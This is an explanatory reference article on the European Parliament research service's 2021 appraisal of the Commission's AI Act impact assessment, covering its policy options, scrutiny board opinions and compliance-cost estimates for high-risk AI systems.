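# The European Parliament's 2021 appraisal of the impact assessment behind the EU AI Act

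## What is the appraisal, and what is it meant to do?

The *Initial Appraisal of a European Commission Impact Assessment on the Artificial Intelligence Act* is a briefing that Hubert Dalli wrote for the European Parliament in July 2021. Dalli worked for the European Parliamentary Research Service, Parliament's in-house research department and think tank. On 21 April that year, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act and attached an impact assessment, which is a report on the problem, the possible policies and their likely effects. Dalli's task was to judge the quality of that report. Parliament calls a short briefing of this type an initial appraisal, and the research service's Ex-Ante Impact Assessment Unit writes them.

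*Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the research service's digest of its own publications on AI, includes a summary of the briefing. According to the summary, Dalli offered "an initial analysis of the strengths and weaknesses" of the Commission's report. The rest of the summary concerns a communication of April 2018 in which the Commission committed to boosting the EU's industrial capacity in AI, preparing for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and securing an ethical and legal framework. The full text of the briefing was not available for this account, which is based on the digest, the unit's published description of its method and the Commission's own documents. The briefing's length and exact layout are therefore unconfirmed, though the unit builds every initial appraisal around the same set of checks.

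Parliament had provisionally referred the proposal to its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), so IMCO was the briefing's first audience. The referral was still provisional in November 2021, when *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) listed IMCO as the committee responsible. It listed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats group, as rapporteur (the member who steers a proposal through committee). IMCO later shared the lead with the committee on civil liberties (LIBE).

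An initial appraisal does not state Parliament's position. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the unit's staff, includes the unit's publication terms in a notice at the front. Under those terms, the document is background material for members and staff, its authors are solely responsible for the content, and the opinions in it are not an official position of Parliament. Dalli's briefing has no higher standing and is one analyst's judgement, which members were free to use or ignore.

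### The proposal and its impact assessment

In 2020, Parliament passed several resolutions on AI, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, asked the Commission for concrete proposals that were risk-based and proportionate (European Parliament, 2024). In response, the Commission sorted AI systems by the risk they pose. It proposed to ban systems whose risks it considered unacceptable. High-risk systems could go on the EU market only if they met set requirements. Among other things, their providers would need a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for ensuring that their products meet the rules. The systems would also have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that the Commission adapted from EU product safety law. Limited-risk systems would carry only light transparency duties. Parliament and the Council negotiated over this text for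 three years, and it became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page on the file.

Dalli appraised the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a two-part document with the reference SWD(2021) 84. According to the Commission's web page *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), it was meant to examine whether the EU had good reason to act on AI, what the EU should aim for and what effects each policy option would have. An impact assessment compares policy options, which are alternative courses of action, against a baseline, which is an account of what would happen without new EU action. If the baseline is vague, the reader cannot tell how much of a predicted benefit or cost would result from the new law and how much would have occurred anyway.

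Much of the cost analysis for the AI Act came from a supporting study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Any discussion of the study's figures should distinguish compliance cost, which is what a firm spends to meet the requirements, from the cost of having someone verify that the firm has met them. Both can weigh more heavily on a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) than on a large company, because a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed expense.

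The 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making between Parliament, the Council and the Commission covers both impact assessments and Parliament's use of them. The Commission undertook to assess any initiative likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. As a general rule, it also assesses the initiatives in its annual work programme, which in 2020 included the AI framework. Parliament undertook to take full account of the Commission's assessments when it considers the proposals they accompany. It remains free to disagree with them, and under the Agreement an impact assessment is not a substitute for a political decision.

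The Agreement also commits Parliament and the Council to assessing the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider this appropriate and necessary. Each decides for itself what counts as substantial. This commitment is much looser than the Commission's. In Parliament, the unit that writes the initial appraisals also carries out these assessments, but only when a committee asks.

### Two reviews of the same assessment

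Two bodies check the quality of an impact assessment, at different times. The first is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal review body, which reads every draft before the commissioners adopt the proposal. Its opinion is positive, positive with reservations or negative. A negative opinion sends the draft back to the department that wrote it to be revised and resubmitted, but the Board cannot block a proposal. Anglmayer and colleagues counted five proposals between 2019 and 2024 that the Commission put forward after two negative opinions. The Board gave two opinions on the AI Act draft, and the second, on *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, was positive.

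Parliament checks the final version of the impact assessment after publication, whereas the Board reviews drafts, so Dalli's briefing and the Board's opinions concern different texts. The Commission does not release the drafts, even to Parliament, which called for access to them in 2022. An analyst in the unit can therefore compare the final assessment with the Board's published criticisms, but has to infer what the Commission changed in response. The published version may no longer contain a fault that the Board found in a draft, so a criticism by the Board is not evidence that Dalli made the same one.

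### How the unit makes an initial appraisal

The unit begins with seven questions, which Anglmayer and colleagues set out. The analyst checks whether the impact assessment answers each of them clearly:

1. What is the problem, and why is it one?
2. Why should the EU act, rather than leave the matter to the member states, and does the action go further than it needs to?
3. What should the initiative achieve?
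4. Which options could achieve it?
5. What economic, social, environmental and other impacts would the options have, and on whom?
6. How do the options compare in effectiveness, efficiency and coherence?
7. How will the EU monitor and later evaluate the result?

Three further checks reflect Parliament's role in scrutinising the Commission. First, the analyst examines the consultation of stakeholders and the quality and openness of the data and research behind the assessment. Second, the analyst checks whether the Commission acted on the Board's recommendations. Third, the analyst compares the assessment with the proposal to see whether the Commission explained any departure from the assessment's conclusions. The Commission may depart from them, since the choice of policy is political, but Parliament wants to know why.

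The unit takes its criteria mainly from the Better Regulation Guidelines, the Commission's own rules for impact assessments. It adds points from Parliament's resolutions, in which members have asked, for example, for attention to gender equality and to the cost of not acting at EU level. It also uses Parliament's *Impact Assessment Handbook* of 2017, which itself draws on the Guidelines and the 2016 Agreement. The unit therefore mostly holds the Commission to standards the Commission set for itself. Dalli's July 2021 briefing used the Guidelines as they stood before the Commission revised them that November. The revision added, among other things, a "one in, one out" rule for offsetting new administrative burdens.

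An initial appraisal is a check on the method of the Commission's impact assessment. It does not cover whether the AI Act was a good law or whether its bans went far enough. The research service dealt with the content of the proposal in a separate briefing by Madiega, which covers the risk tiers and the amendments that stakeholders and experts were asking for. An initial appraisal also does not include new estimates of what a law would cost or achieve. The analyst can point out that a cost figure is poorly supported, but will not supply a better one. A committee that wants a better figure has to ask for more work. On request, the unit will write a detailed appraisal, or its own impact assessment to complement or replace parts of the Commission's. A committee can also ask the Commission to explain a weak passage.

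### The unit's 2025 review of its appraisals

In February 2025 the unit published a review by Anglmayer and colleagues of 143 initial appraisals, which gives some idea of what the unit normally finds. The appraisals covered proposals that the Commission adopted between December 2019 and November 2024. The Commission published 203 impact assessments in that period, more than the unit had the capacity to appraise. The unit gave preference to two categories, and the AI Act fell into both: items from the Commission's work programme, and proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing.

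The unit rated each assessment from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on ten dimensions, which follow the checks described above with slight regrouping. For example, consultation and data are scored separately, and the comparison of options has no score of its own. The overall average was 3.5, which the unit classes as satisfactory, up from 3.1 in its previous review. The average was 3.3 for the 45 appraised assessments that accompanied proposals of 2021, including the AI Act's. The unit chose the sample and rated it itself, so the scores are better evidence of what its analysts think of the Commission's work than of how an independent panel would grade it.

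The range of options and the assessment of impacts received the lowest marks, at 3.2 each. Almost four in five assessments had at least three options besides the baseline, but the number of options was a poor guide to how much choice there was. Anglmayer and colleagues judged the alternatives realistic in 66% of cases, partly realistic in 28% and unrealistic in about 6%. In the previous review, only 49% had passed. A recurring fault was that options were "built around each other", with the same measures in all of them. The Commission warns against this in its guidance because it makes the impacts hard to tell apart and favours whatever the options have in common. About 47% of the assessments included an option without legislation.

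On money the record was patchier, and benefits fared worse than costs.

| | Fully quantified | Partly quantified |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, all 143 assessments | 42% | 52% |
| Benefits, all 143 assessments | 26% | 60% |
| Costs, 45 assessments from 2021 | 14 | 26 |
| Benefits, 45 assessments from 2021 | 7 | 28 |

Some of this gap is hard to close, because the unit accepted that the benefits could not have been quantified in 6% of all cases. The share of assessments with fully quantified costs rose from 31% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, and Anglmayer and colleagues think the "one in, one out" rule may be part of the reason. They also found that readers often could not check the figures at their source. When the unit's analysts were writing, the supporting studies were publicly available in 57% of cases, partly available in 10% and unavailable in 23%. The remaining assessments did not indicate whether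 they relied on such a study. The assessments addressed impacts on SMEs fully in 57% of cases and not at all in about 13%.

The AI Act appraisal is number 24 in the review's annex, a list of titles and dates. Anglmayer and colleagues published individual overall scores for only five assessments, the four weakest at 2.4 and the strongest, on toy safety, at 4.7. The AI Act assessment is not among them, and its score can't be worked out from the 2021 average. The unit says that assessments with high overall scores can be weak on particular dimensions and those with low scores strong on some.

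## What does the appraisal say about the policy options?

The summary of the briefing in *Artificial Intelligence Act* does not cover the policy options, so Dalli's judgement of them is not available. The verdicts below are this reference's own reading, not Dalli's, and are based on applying the published criteria of Dalli's unit to the Commission's text.

### The problems and the objectives

The European Commission began its impact assessment with six problems:

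1. AI increases the risks to people's safety and security.
2. AI increases the risk of violations of fundamental rights and EU values.
3. Public authorities lack the powers, procedures and resources to check that AI complies with the law.
4. Businesses are unsure how existing rules apply to AI, and this discourages them from developing or using it.
5. Mistrust would slow down AI development in Europe and make the EU economy less competitive.
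6. Diverging national measures create obstacles to a single market for AI and threaten the EU's "digital sovereignty".

The Commission traced these problems to five characteristics of AI systems. Opacity and complexity make it hard to detect or prove a breach of the law. Some systems continue to learn while in use, which can create risks that existing law doesn't address. Some act with little or no human intervention, which can affect safety. AI systems also depend on data, and may reproduce or worsen any bias in it. In the Commission's account, the five characteristics lead directly to the first three problems, which lead to the others: companies face legal uncertainty, businesses and the public hesitate to use AI, and national governments respond with their own rules.

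The analysis found specific gaps in EU product safety law. The rules applied to software built into a product, but generally not to stand-alone software (medical devices were an exception) or to software uploaded after the product went on sale. They also did not cover services based on AI, such as transport services. The checks required before sale were designed for products that stay the same afterwards. The Commission's examples included a medical imaging device that misdiagnoses patients who are poorly represented in its training data, and an industrial robot that is designed to maximise the work rate in a workshop and injures someone in a situation its designers did not foresee.

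From the problems the Commission derived four specific objectives:

- to ensure that AI systems on the EU market are safe and respect fundamental rights and EU values;
- to ensure legal certainty, so as to encourage investment and innovation;
- to improve governance and the enforcement of the rules on fundamental rights and safety;
- to help a single market for lawful, safe and trustworthy AI to develop, and to prevent it from fragmenting.

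### The options and how the Commission compared them

The Commission compared five options with the baseline. The table's last column gives the approximate length of each option's description, estimated from the page numbers in the table of contents.

| Option | What the EU would do | Whom the new rules would bind | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Adopt no new law on AI | Nobody | 2 |
| 1 | Set up a voluntary labelling scheme by law | Firms that choose to use the label | 4 |
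| 2 | Deal with AI sector by sector, as the need arises | Firms in the sectors concerned | 5 |
| 3 | Adopt one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI | Those responsible for high-risk systems | 13 |
| 3+ (preferred) | Adopt option 3 and add codes of conduct for other AI | As in option 3; the codes are voluntary | 1 |
| 4 | Adopt one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements for all AI | Those responsible for any AI system | Under 1 |

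Without new rules, the Commission expected companies to keep adopting ethics principles to reassure their customers. It did not think these principles would create enough trust, since nobody outside the company could enforce them and consumers would have to work out which promises applied to which product. It feared that untrustworthy products would follow and that the public would then turn against AI in general. The Commission accepted that better techniques for transparency and fairness might help. It also thought consumers might eventually prefer companies with a good record, but only after a number of incidents, and this would favour large firms with well-known brands over SMEs.

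The Commission then compared how well each option would achieve the four objectives, along with its efficiency, coherence and proportionality (whether it went further than necessary). Option 3+ ranked highest. The Commission's main argument for it was that it would protect people without imposing the same costs on every developer, because it placed obligations only where the risk of serious harm was high. The codes of conduct would let other providers adopt similar standards voluntarily.

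Much of the case against the alternatives follows from the problem analysis. A label that authorities can enforce improves on a company's own ethics principles, but the firms with the riskiest products can decline to use it. If AI can be part of any product or service, as the Commission argued, sector-by-sector rules suit it badly. They could also leave gaps between sectors and define AI differently in each. Option 4 avoids the problems with both approaches, but it would place the same duties on a spam filter as on software that screens job applicants.

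### The Board's negative opinion of December 2020

The Commission department in charge submitted a draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, which it later released together with its positive one (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The negative opinion lists three significant shortcomings. The draft was unclear about how the AI Act would interact with other AI initiatives, especially the planned liability rules. It did not discuss "the precise content of the options". It also left open whether the costs would keep SMEs out of the market.

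The Board found that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and said too little about what each would require. It also found that the set of options was incomplete and not linked closely enough to the problems, and that the draft did not explain why the Commission had discarded some options. The Board wanted a firm justification for the preferred option's ban on four practices, and it asked the Commission to define and substantiate the lists of high-risk systems and obligations. It also asked for possible alternatives to the ban and both lists, because these were "choices that policy makers need to be informed about".

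Two of the Board's questions concerned the logic of the preferred option. The Commission had described AI as complex, continuously adapting and unpredictable, so the Board asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty, which was one of the Commission's aims. A law based on risk categories requires someone to predict how a system will behave or how people will use it, which the problem analysis suggests is hard.

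The published version fixed part of this. In it, the European Commission explained that the AI Act was the first of three related initiatives and that the other two were outside the scope of the assessment. Those two were liability rules planned for late 2021 or early 2022 and a revision of sectoral safety laws. The published version also included two pages on the options the Commission had discarded early and thirteen pages on option 3, far more than a description of legal form would need.

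The department resubmitted the report on 23 February 2021. In its second opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board noted "significant improvements" and said that the Commission had clarified the content of the options, among other points. It asked for one further improvement, on the costs, and did not repeat its request for alternative bans or an alternative high-risk list. This means that the Board was content for the proposal to go ahead, but it is weak evidence that the Commission had supplied the alternatives. It is not known whether Dalli considered the changes sufficient.

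### The problem definition and objectives against the unit's criteria

The European Commission's problem definition is a good answer to the unit's first question, which is what the problem is and why it is one. The Commission identified who each problem affects, gave a cause for each and pointed to particular gaps in existing law. The evidence is stronger for some problems than for others. The gaps in product safety law existed in 2021 and anyone could check them, but the fifth problem is a forecast about what mistrust "would" do. The sixth is partly a forecast, since several member states were still only considering binding rules.

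The Commission's diagnosis partly conflicts with its description of the technology. According to a footnote in the introduction, most AI systems were still rule-based, following rules written by programmers, while continuous adaptation and dependence on training data are mainly features of systems that learn. The Commission acknowledged that a system may have only some of the five characteristics, and that the risk of a "black box" grows with their number. This supports its decision not to regulate all AI in the same way. But the five characteristics can't determine which systems are high-risk, because a simple rule-based program that decides who receives a welfare benefit can do serious harm without being opaque or adaptive.

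The objectives match the problems closely. The first covers safety and rights, the second legal uncertainty, the third weak enforcement, and the fourth mistrust and fragmentation. But they are hard to measure. The Better Regulation Guidelines call for specific and measurable objectives, and none of the four, as worded, includes a quantity or a date. In December 2020, the Board had already asked the Commission to make clear what success would look like.

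### Range, distinctness and proportionality

The Commission's five options ranged from a voluntary label to obligations for every AI system. All five, including the label, would have involved EU legislation, so none relied only on guidance or on industry's own commitments.

Three of the five policy options share a core. Option 3+ is option 3 with voluntary codes added, and option 4 extends option 3's mandatory approach to all AI. This partly explains why the descriptions of 3+ and 4 are short, since the Commission had no need to repeat what it had said under option 3. The comparison between 3 and 3+ was also rather uneven, because adding codes that impose no obligations could hardly make option 3 worse. The substantive choices were whether the rules should be mandatory, whether one law should cover all sectors, and whether it should apply to high-risk AI or to all AI.

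The European Commission had a fairly strong case on subsidiarity, the question of why the EU should act instead of the member states. AI products circulate across borders, and the Court of Justice held in the 2004 *Omega* case that a member state may restrict free movement if this is necessary and proportionate to protect fundamental rights. A country worried about AI could therefore lawfully act alone, which would harm the single market. In their responses to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, all the member states supported coordinated action at EU level. Parliament had suggested the main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the single market.

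These arguments favour EU action over the baseline, but they do little to distinguish between the options, which all involved EU action. Proportionality is more useful for that. The Commission gave it less than a page of its own in the comparison, although the design of option 3+ reflects it by exempting most AI from mandatory requirements. Whether option 3+ was proportionate depends on how "high-risk" is defined. If the category is too wide, firms pay for safeguards that bring little benefit, and if it is too narrow, people remain exposed to the harms that the Commission set out to prevent.

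### Was there a real choice of bans and high-risk uses?

The options differ in how far mandatory rules should reach and in what type of law should contain them. None of them keeps the same general approach while changing the list of banned practices or high-risk uses. A member of Parliament who agreed with option 3+ but wanted to ban one more practice, or take one use off the high-risk list, could not have learned from the comparison of options how the costs and benefits would change.

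Some passages in the impact assessment suggest that the Commission had settled these matters before it compared the options. In the introduction, the Commission wrote that the new legal framework should define "high risk" AI, but only options 3 and 3+ depend on such a definition. The chapter on the legal basis, which also comes before the options, refers to rules in "this Regulation" that restrict law enforcement's use of real-time remote biometric identification, meaning the use of AI to identify people at a distance as events happen, for example by their faces. The Commission wrote that these rules were unrelated to the internal market and therefore needed a second legal basis, Article 16 of the Treaty, which concerns data protection. Since the restriction was separate enough to need its own legal basis, the Commission could easily have made it a sub-option, with a full ban and no ban as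 the alternatives.

In the Commission's defence, the order of the chapters need not be the order in which officials made their decisions, and authors often write an introduction last. The extreme options also bear on classification, since neither a voluntary label nor a law that treats all AI alike needs a high-risk list. Option 2 would have let legislators decide sector by sector which uses needed rules. The Commission also discussed Parliament's own proposals of October 2020 in the chapter on the options, so readers could see that other designs existed. Testing every possible list would have been impractical, since a dozen disputed uses can be combined in more than 4,000 ways. But two or three variants of option 3, such as a narrow, a medium and a broad list, would have been manageable and much closer to what the Board had asked for.

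The omission mattered because people later argued about these points. According to the summary of Madiega's briefing in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, by November 2021 stakeholders and experts generally supported the proposal but wanted a longer list of prohibited systems and a revised definition of AI. Few of the disputes in the digest were about whether to have a label or a sectoral approach instead, which was the choice the impact assessment had examined most thoroughly.

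### Does the proposal match the preferred option?

The main design of the Commission's proposal followed option 3+. It was one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. AI counted as high-risk if it was used in certain products that EU safety law already regulated, or for a purpose listed in an annex. The Commission could add to that list later, which left the Board's question about legal certainty partly open.

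The proposal also contained two elements that the title of option 3+ leaves out, the transparency duties for limited-risk systems and the bans. The bans are the most restrictive part of the law, and a reader who relied on the options' titles would have missed them. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already treated four prohibited practices as part of the preferred option in December 2020, four months before the proposal.

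## What does the appraisal say about the evidence and the cost estimates?

The research service's digest does not include any judgement by Dalli on the evidence or the cost estimates either. The judgements below come from comparing the Commission's impact assessment with its supporting study and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion.

### Experts, consultations and literature

The European Commission drew on work that began in 2018, when it set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group. The group wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and revised them after receiving more than 500 submissions. Over 350 organisations then tested a checklist for applying them. In 2020, more than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the Commission's White Paper on AI. That July the Commission published an inception impact assessment, an early outline of the possible options, and received over 130 further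 comments. According to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020), the outline contained four approaches, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI.

The supporting study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), analyses in detail the responses to the White Paper consultation, including 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from businesses, NGOs, academic institutions and others. It also reviews the literature on the risks of AI, compares policies in seven countries and estimates the costs of regulation. The study is on the Commission's website, on a page titled *Study supporting the impact assessment of the AI regulation*.

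Opinions in the consultation varied widely by type of respondent. Of the 34 businesses that wrote about remote biometric identification, only one wanted to ban it in public spaces. Almost half of the respondents who did want a ban were NGOs. The totals in an open consultation therefore depend heavily on who chooses to reply. In December 2020 the Board asked the Commission to give more weight to SMEs and to minority views, but it did not repeat the request in its second opinion.

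The consultation provided little information about costs. The Commission reported that more than three quarters of companies did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation, while at least 14% of SMEs and 13% of large companies raised compliance costs in their position papers. This is weak evidence that the costs would be low, because respondents were commenting on a White Paper and had no legal text on which to base an estimate.

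### How the study priced one AI system

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method first developed in the Netherlands to measure administrative burdens. They chose a German version that includes standard times for common office tasks. For each of the five requirements in the White Paper, they listed the tasks a firm would have to do and estimated how many minutes each would take. They multiplied the time by an hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and added the cost of extra staff and purchases.

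The cost estimate for human oversight, for example, includes €864 for 27 hours of work, €500 for software and €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year.

| Requirement | Hours | Labour | Extra staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
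| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of €170,000, which the study uses as the price of a typical AI system. Renda and colleagues took this price from software companies' web pages, which quoted $6,000 to $300,000 for a custom system. They treated €170,000 of spending as one "AI unit", so a system that cost €340,000 to develop counted as two units and had twice the compliance cost. Using a standard unit makes it easy to scale the estimate to the whole economy, but it probably understates the burden on cheap systems, since a developer needs about as long to read the law for a €20,000 system as for a €200,000 one.

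The wage was the most disputed input. Most experts at an October workshop said €32 was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues kept it because their critics worked in the EU's richer economies. Most of the extra spending in the table is also staff time at roughly the same rate, so a wage of €48 would raise the total to about €41,000.

The study also leaves out the cost of launching a product late and the cost of external legal advice, for which firms reported fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. But the €29,277 is the cost for a firm that doesn't already do any of the required work. The study also contains small arithmetic errors. For instance, it lists the cost of 30 hours of security testing at €200 an hour as €5,000 instead of €6,000.

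### From one system to the whole economy

To estimate the compliance cost for the EU, Renda and colleagues divided forecast EU spending on AI by €170,000 to get a number of units, then multiplied that number by €29,277. They used two market forecasts and assumed that the EU would account for 22% of the world market. On these figures, the EU would spend €32 billion to €66 billion on AI in 2025, or about 186,000 to 390,000 units, and compliance would cost €5.5 billion to €11.4 billion if the law covered all AI.

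Renda and colleagues then made two reductions. The first was for work that firms would do anyway, which the study calls business as usual. They had no direct data on this, so they ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data. They assumed that IT firms would avoid half of the cost and that other sectors would avoid less at first but catch up over time. By 2025 the average saving was 36%, which brought the cost per unit down to €18,629. Heavy use of data is at best a rough guide to how much of the work a firm would do anyway, because a firm can use a lot of data without ever having tested its software for discrimination.

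The second reduction was much larger. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI spending would go on high-risk systems, which cut the total for 2025 to between €347 million and €726 million. They acknowledged that nobody knew the real share and that it would depend on how the law defined high-risk AI. The Commission used a range of 5% to 15%, reasoning that high-risk uses were exceptional. It said it could not give a precise estimate because legislators had not yet decided on the list of high-risk uses.

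The total is proportional to this share. Under the study's higher market forecast, it is about €360 million at a 5% share and about €1.1 billion at 15%. The cost of the AI Act therefore depended largely on the high-risk list, and the Commission had not compared alternative versions.

### Verification and quality management

Renda and colleagues based their model of verification on EU law for medical devices, which offers two main routes. In a type examination, a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) reviews and tests a single product. They estimated that this would cost €23,000 per AI system, of which €4,800 was for preparing documents and €18,200 for the notified body's fees. If the product already had to pass a similar check, the extra cost fell to €16,800.

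In the second route, the notified body audits the firm's quality management system and reviews the documents for each product. The cost figures for this route matter a lot to small firms but have a narrow basis. They came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees and one medical device. Setting up a quality management system would cost it €80,000 to €160,000. With audits, an information security system and the product review, the one-off costs would be €193,000 to €330,050. The same firm would pay €117,750 to €174,800 if it only had to upgrade an existing system. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

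The study's EU-wide total is also problematic because it assumes that every high-risk system would undergo type examination by a notified body. Experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies rarely if ever carry out these examinations on medical software, because they lack the expertise, cannot test software exhaustively and fear being held liable for a defect they miss. Under the study's assumption, verification would cost €727 million in 2025, about as much as compliance.

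### Where the Commission's figures differ

The European Commission started from the study's cost data for the same five requirements but arrived at much lower figures. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because any competent firm has to make sure its product works. It also left out the €7,764 for human oversight, because it counted this as a cost to the system's user, not the supplier. The other three requirements add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It then deducted about a third for business as usual, leaving €6,000 to €7,000.

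| | Renda and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, per system | €29,277, or €18,629 after business as usual | €6,000–7,000 |
| Human oversight, per year | €7,764, included above | €5,000–8,000, paid by the user |
| Third-party check, per system | €16,800–23,000 (type examination) | €3,000–7,500 (review of documents) |
| Setting up a quality management system | €80,000–160,000 | No figure |
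| High-risk share | 10% | 5–15% |
| EU compliance cost, 2025 | €347–726 million | €100–500 million |
| EU verification cost, 2025 | €727 million | About €100 million |

Some of these changes are reasonable. Users often bear the cost of human oversight, and the Commission listed that cost separately. The verification figure is lower partly because the Commission planned to let most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Third-party checks would apply only to AI in certain products and to remote biometric identification in public places.

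The deduction for business as usual is harder to justify. The study's 36% saving was an average across all five requirements. The Commission first removed the cost of robustness entirely, on the grounds that firms do this anyway, and then took a similar percentage off the other four requirements, so it may have deducted the cost of some existing practice twice.

The larger gap is the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission's totals leave out. The Commission presumed that any firm subject to a third-party check would already have such a system, since makers of regulated products usually do and customers would insist on one for biometric identification. But under the preferred option, every provider of a high-risk system would need one, including those that check their own compliance. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, may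 well not have one.

### A worked example

Renda and colleagues adapted Cobbaert's figures for smaller firms by treating half of most costs as fixed and scaling the other half to the number of staff. For a firm with 50 employees that wants to sell one high-risk AI system needing a third-party check, their method gives the following first-year costs, in thousands of euros. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

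| | No quality management system | System already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading it, and training staff | 61–121 | 5 |
| Initial audit | 24–49 | 24–49 |
| Information security system and its audit | 47 | 47 |
| Documents and product review | 12–31 | 12–31 |
| Annual audit | 9 | 9 |
| Employee in charge of the system | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 216–319 | 159–202 |

The total in the second column is probably too high. It includes a salary of €62,400 for someone to run the quality management system, but according to the text of the study, a firm that already has such a system would employ that person anyway. Without the salary, the total falls to between €97,000 and €140,000.

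None of these totals includes the cost of meeting the five requirements. Adding the full €29,277 brings the first firm's total to between €245,000 and €348,000, and the second's, without the salary, to between €126,000 and €169,000. This may double count a little, because the €29,277 already includes some of the work on the product documents.

The same system would cost €9,000 to €14,500 by the Commission's figures, plus audit fees of €1,000 to €2,000 a day for an unspecified number of days. The difference comes mostly from the quality management and information security systems. A firm that could check its own compliance would save the auditors' fees but, by the study's figures, would still pay €60,000 to €120,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch.

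### The Board's second opinion

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion, dated 22 March 2021, was positive, but the Board found that the draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and did not give their sources. It could not judge whether fixed costs would keep SMEs and new firms out of the market. It asked the Commission to explain its method, to discuss where and why its figures differed from those in the supporting study, and to consider the costs for SMEs together with the planned support measures.

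The Board attached tables of costs and benefits from the draft. The main costs to business per application were:

- €6,000 to €7,000, once, to comply with the requirements;
- €3,000 to €7,500, once, to verify compliance;
- €5,000 to €8,000, recurring, to stay compliant.

All three ranges are the same in the final assessment, where the Commission explained that the recurring cost was for human oversight. The estimate for public authorities stayed at 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state but rose from 5 to 10 at EU level.

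The tables contain no amounts for benefits. The draft described safer AI and better protection of fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", and greater trust and uptake as "not directly quantifiable". In the final version, the Commission cited a 2020 estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. It did not divide this sum among the policy options, so the figure cannot be used to compare them.

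The Commission met some of the Board's requests. The final text names the supporting study as the source of the estimates, describes the Standard Cost Model, gives reasons for setting aside two of the requirements, and discusses SMEs at greater length. But the main text has no side-by-side comparison with the study, and the Commission's tables omit the study's estimate that entering the market would cost some small firms over €200,000.

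### The €31 billion estimate

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, put the cost of the AI Act far higher, at €31 billion. The CEPS researchers who wrote the supporting study disputed that figure in a published reply.

In the study's own tables, the higher estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion if the law covers all AI and firms do none of the required work already. The total falls to €2.4 billion if only the 10% of AI assumed to be high-risk is counted and the work firms would do anyway is subtracted. The Center may not have calculated its figure this way, but on these inputs €31 billion would be the cost of regulating every AI system, as in option 4, which the Commission had rejected. The lower total leaves out the costs of verification and of setting up quality management systems.

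### SMEs, competitiveness, rights and monitoring

The European Commission gave SMEs a section of their own and accepted that fixed costs would weigh more heavily on them than on large firms. It refused to exempt SMEs, because a small software company can affect millions of people. It thought SMEs would also gain more than large firms from legal certainty, public trust in AI and one set of rules for the whole EU.

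To help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the Commission proposed free testing facilities, lower fees for conformity assessment, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new systems under an authority's supervision. It concluded that the rules "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs". Shortly afterwards it conceded that the support would not fully offset the costs and that some SMEs might stay out of certain high-risk markets. This concession fits the evidence better, because some stakeholders told Renda and colleagues in interviews that they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

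In assessing competitiveness, the Commission weighed higher costs against the extra demand that greater trust might bring, but it had no estimate of the net effect. Its best argument was that foreign companies would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU, so European firms would gain nothing by moving abroad. It recognised that investors might prefer AI outside the high-risk category. It was also willing to lose some products, such as recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider does nothing to stop it discriminating against women.

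The Commission's analysis of fundamental rights is entirely qualitative. The Commission expected better data and record-keeping to prevent some violations and make others easier to prove in court. It acknowledged that checks by independent bodies would protect rights more effectively than checks by providers. Its preferred option nevertheless relied on providers' own checks for most high-risk systems outside regulated products. That choice kept verification costs down, but the Commission did not estimate how it would affect people's rights.

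The impact assessment ends with a short chapter on monitoring. The Board asked for specific indicators in its first opinion and did not raise the matter in its second. For the costs, the most useful figures to track would be the share of AI systems that count as high-risk and the number of providers that have to build a quality management system from scratch.

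## What use did Parliament make of the appraisal?

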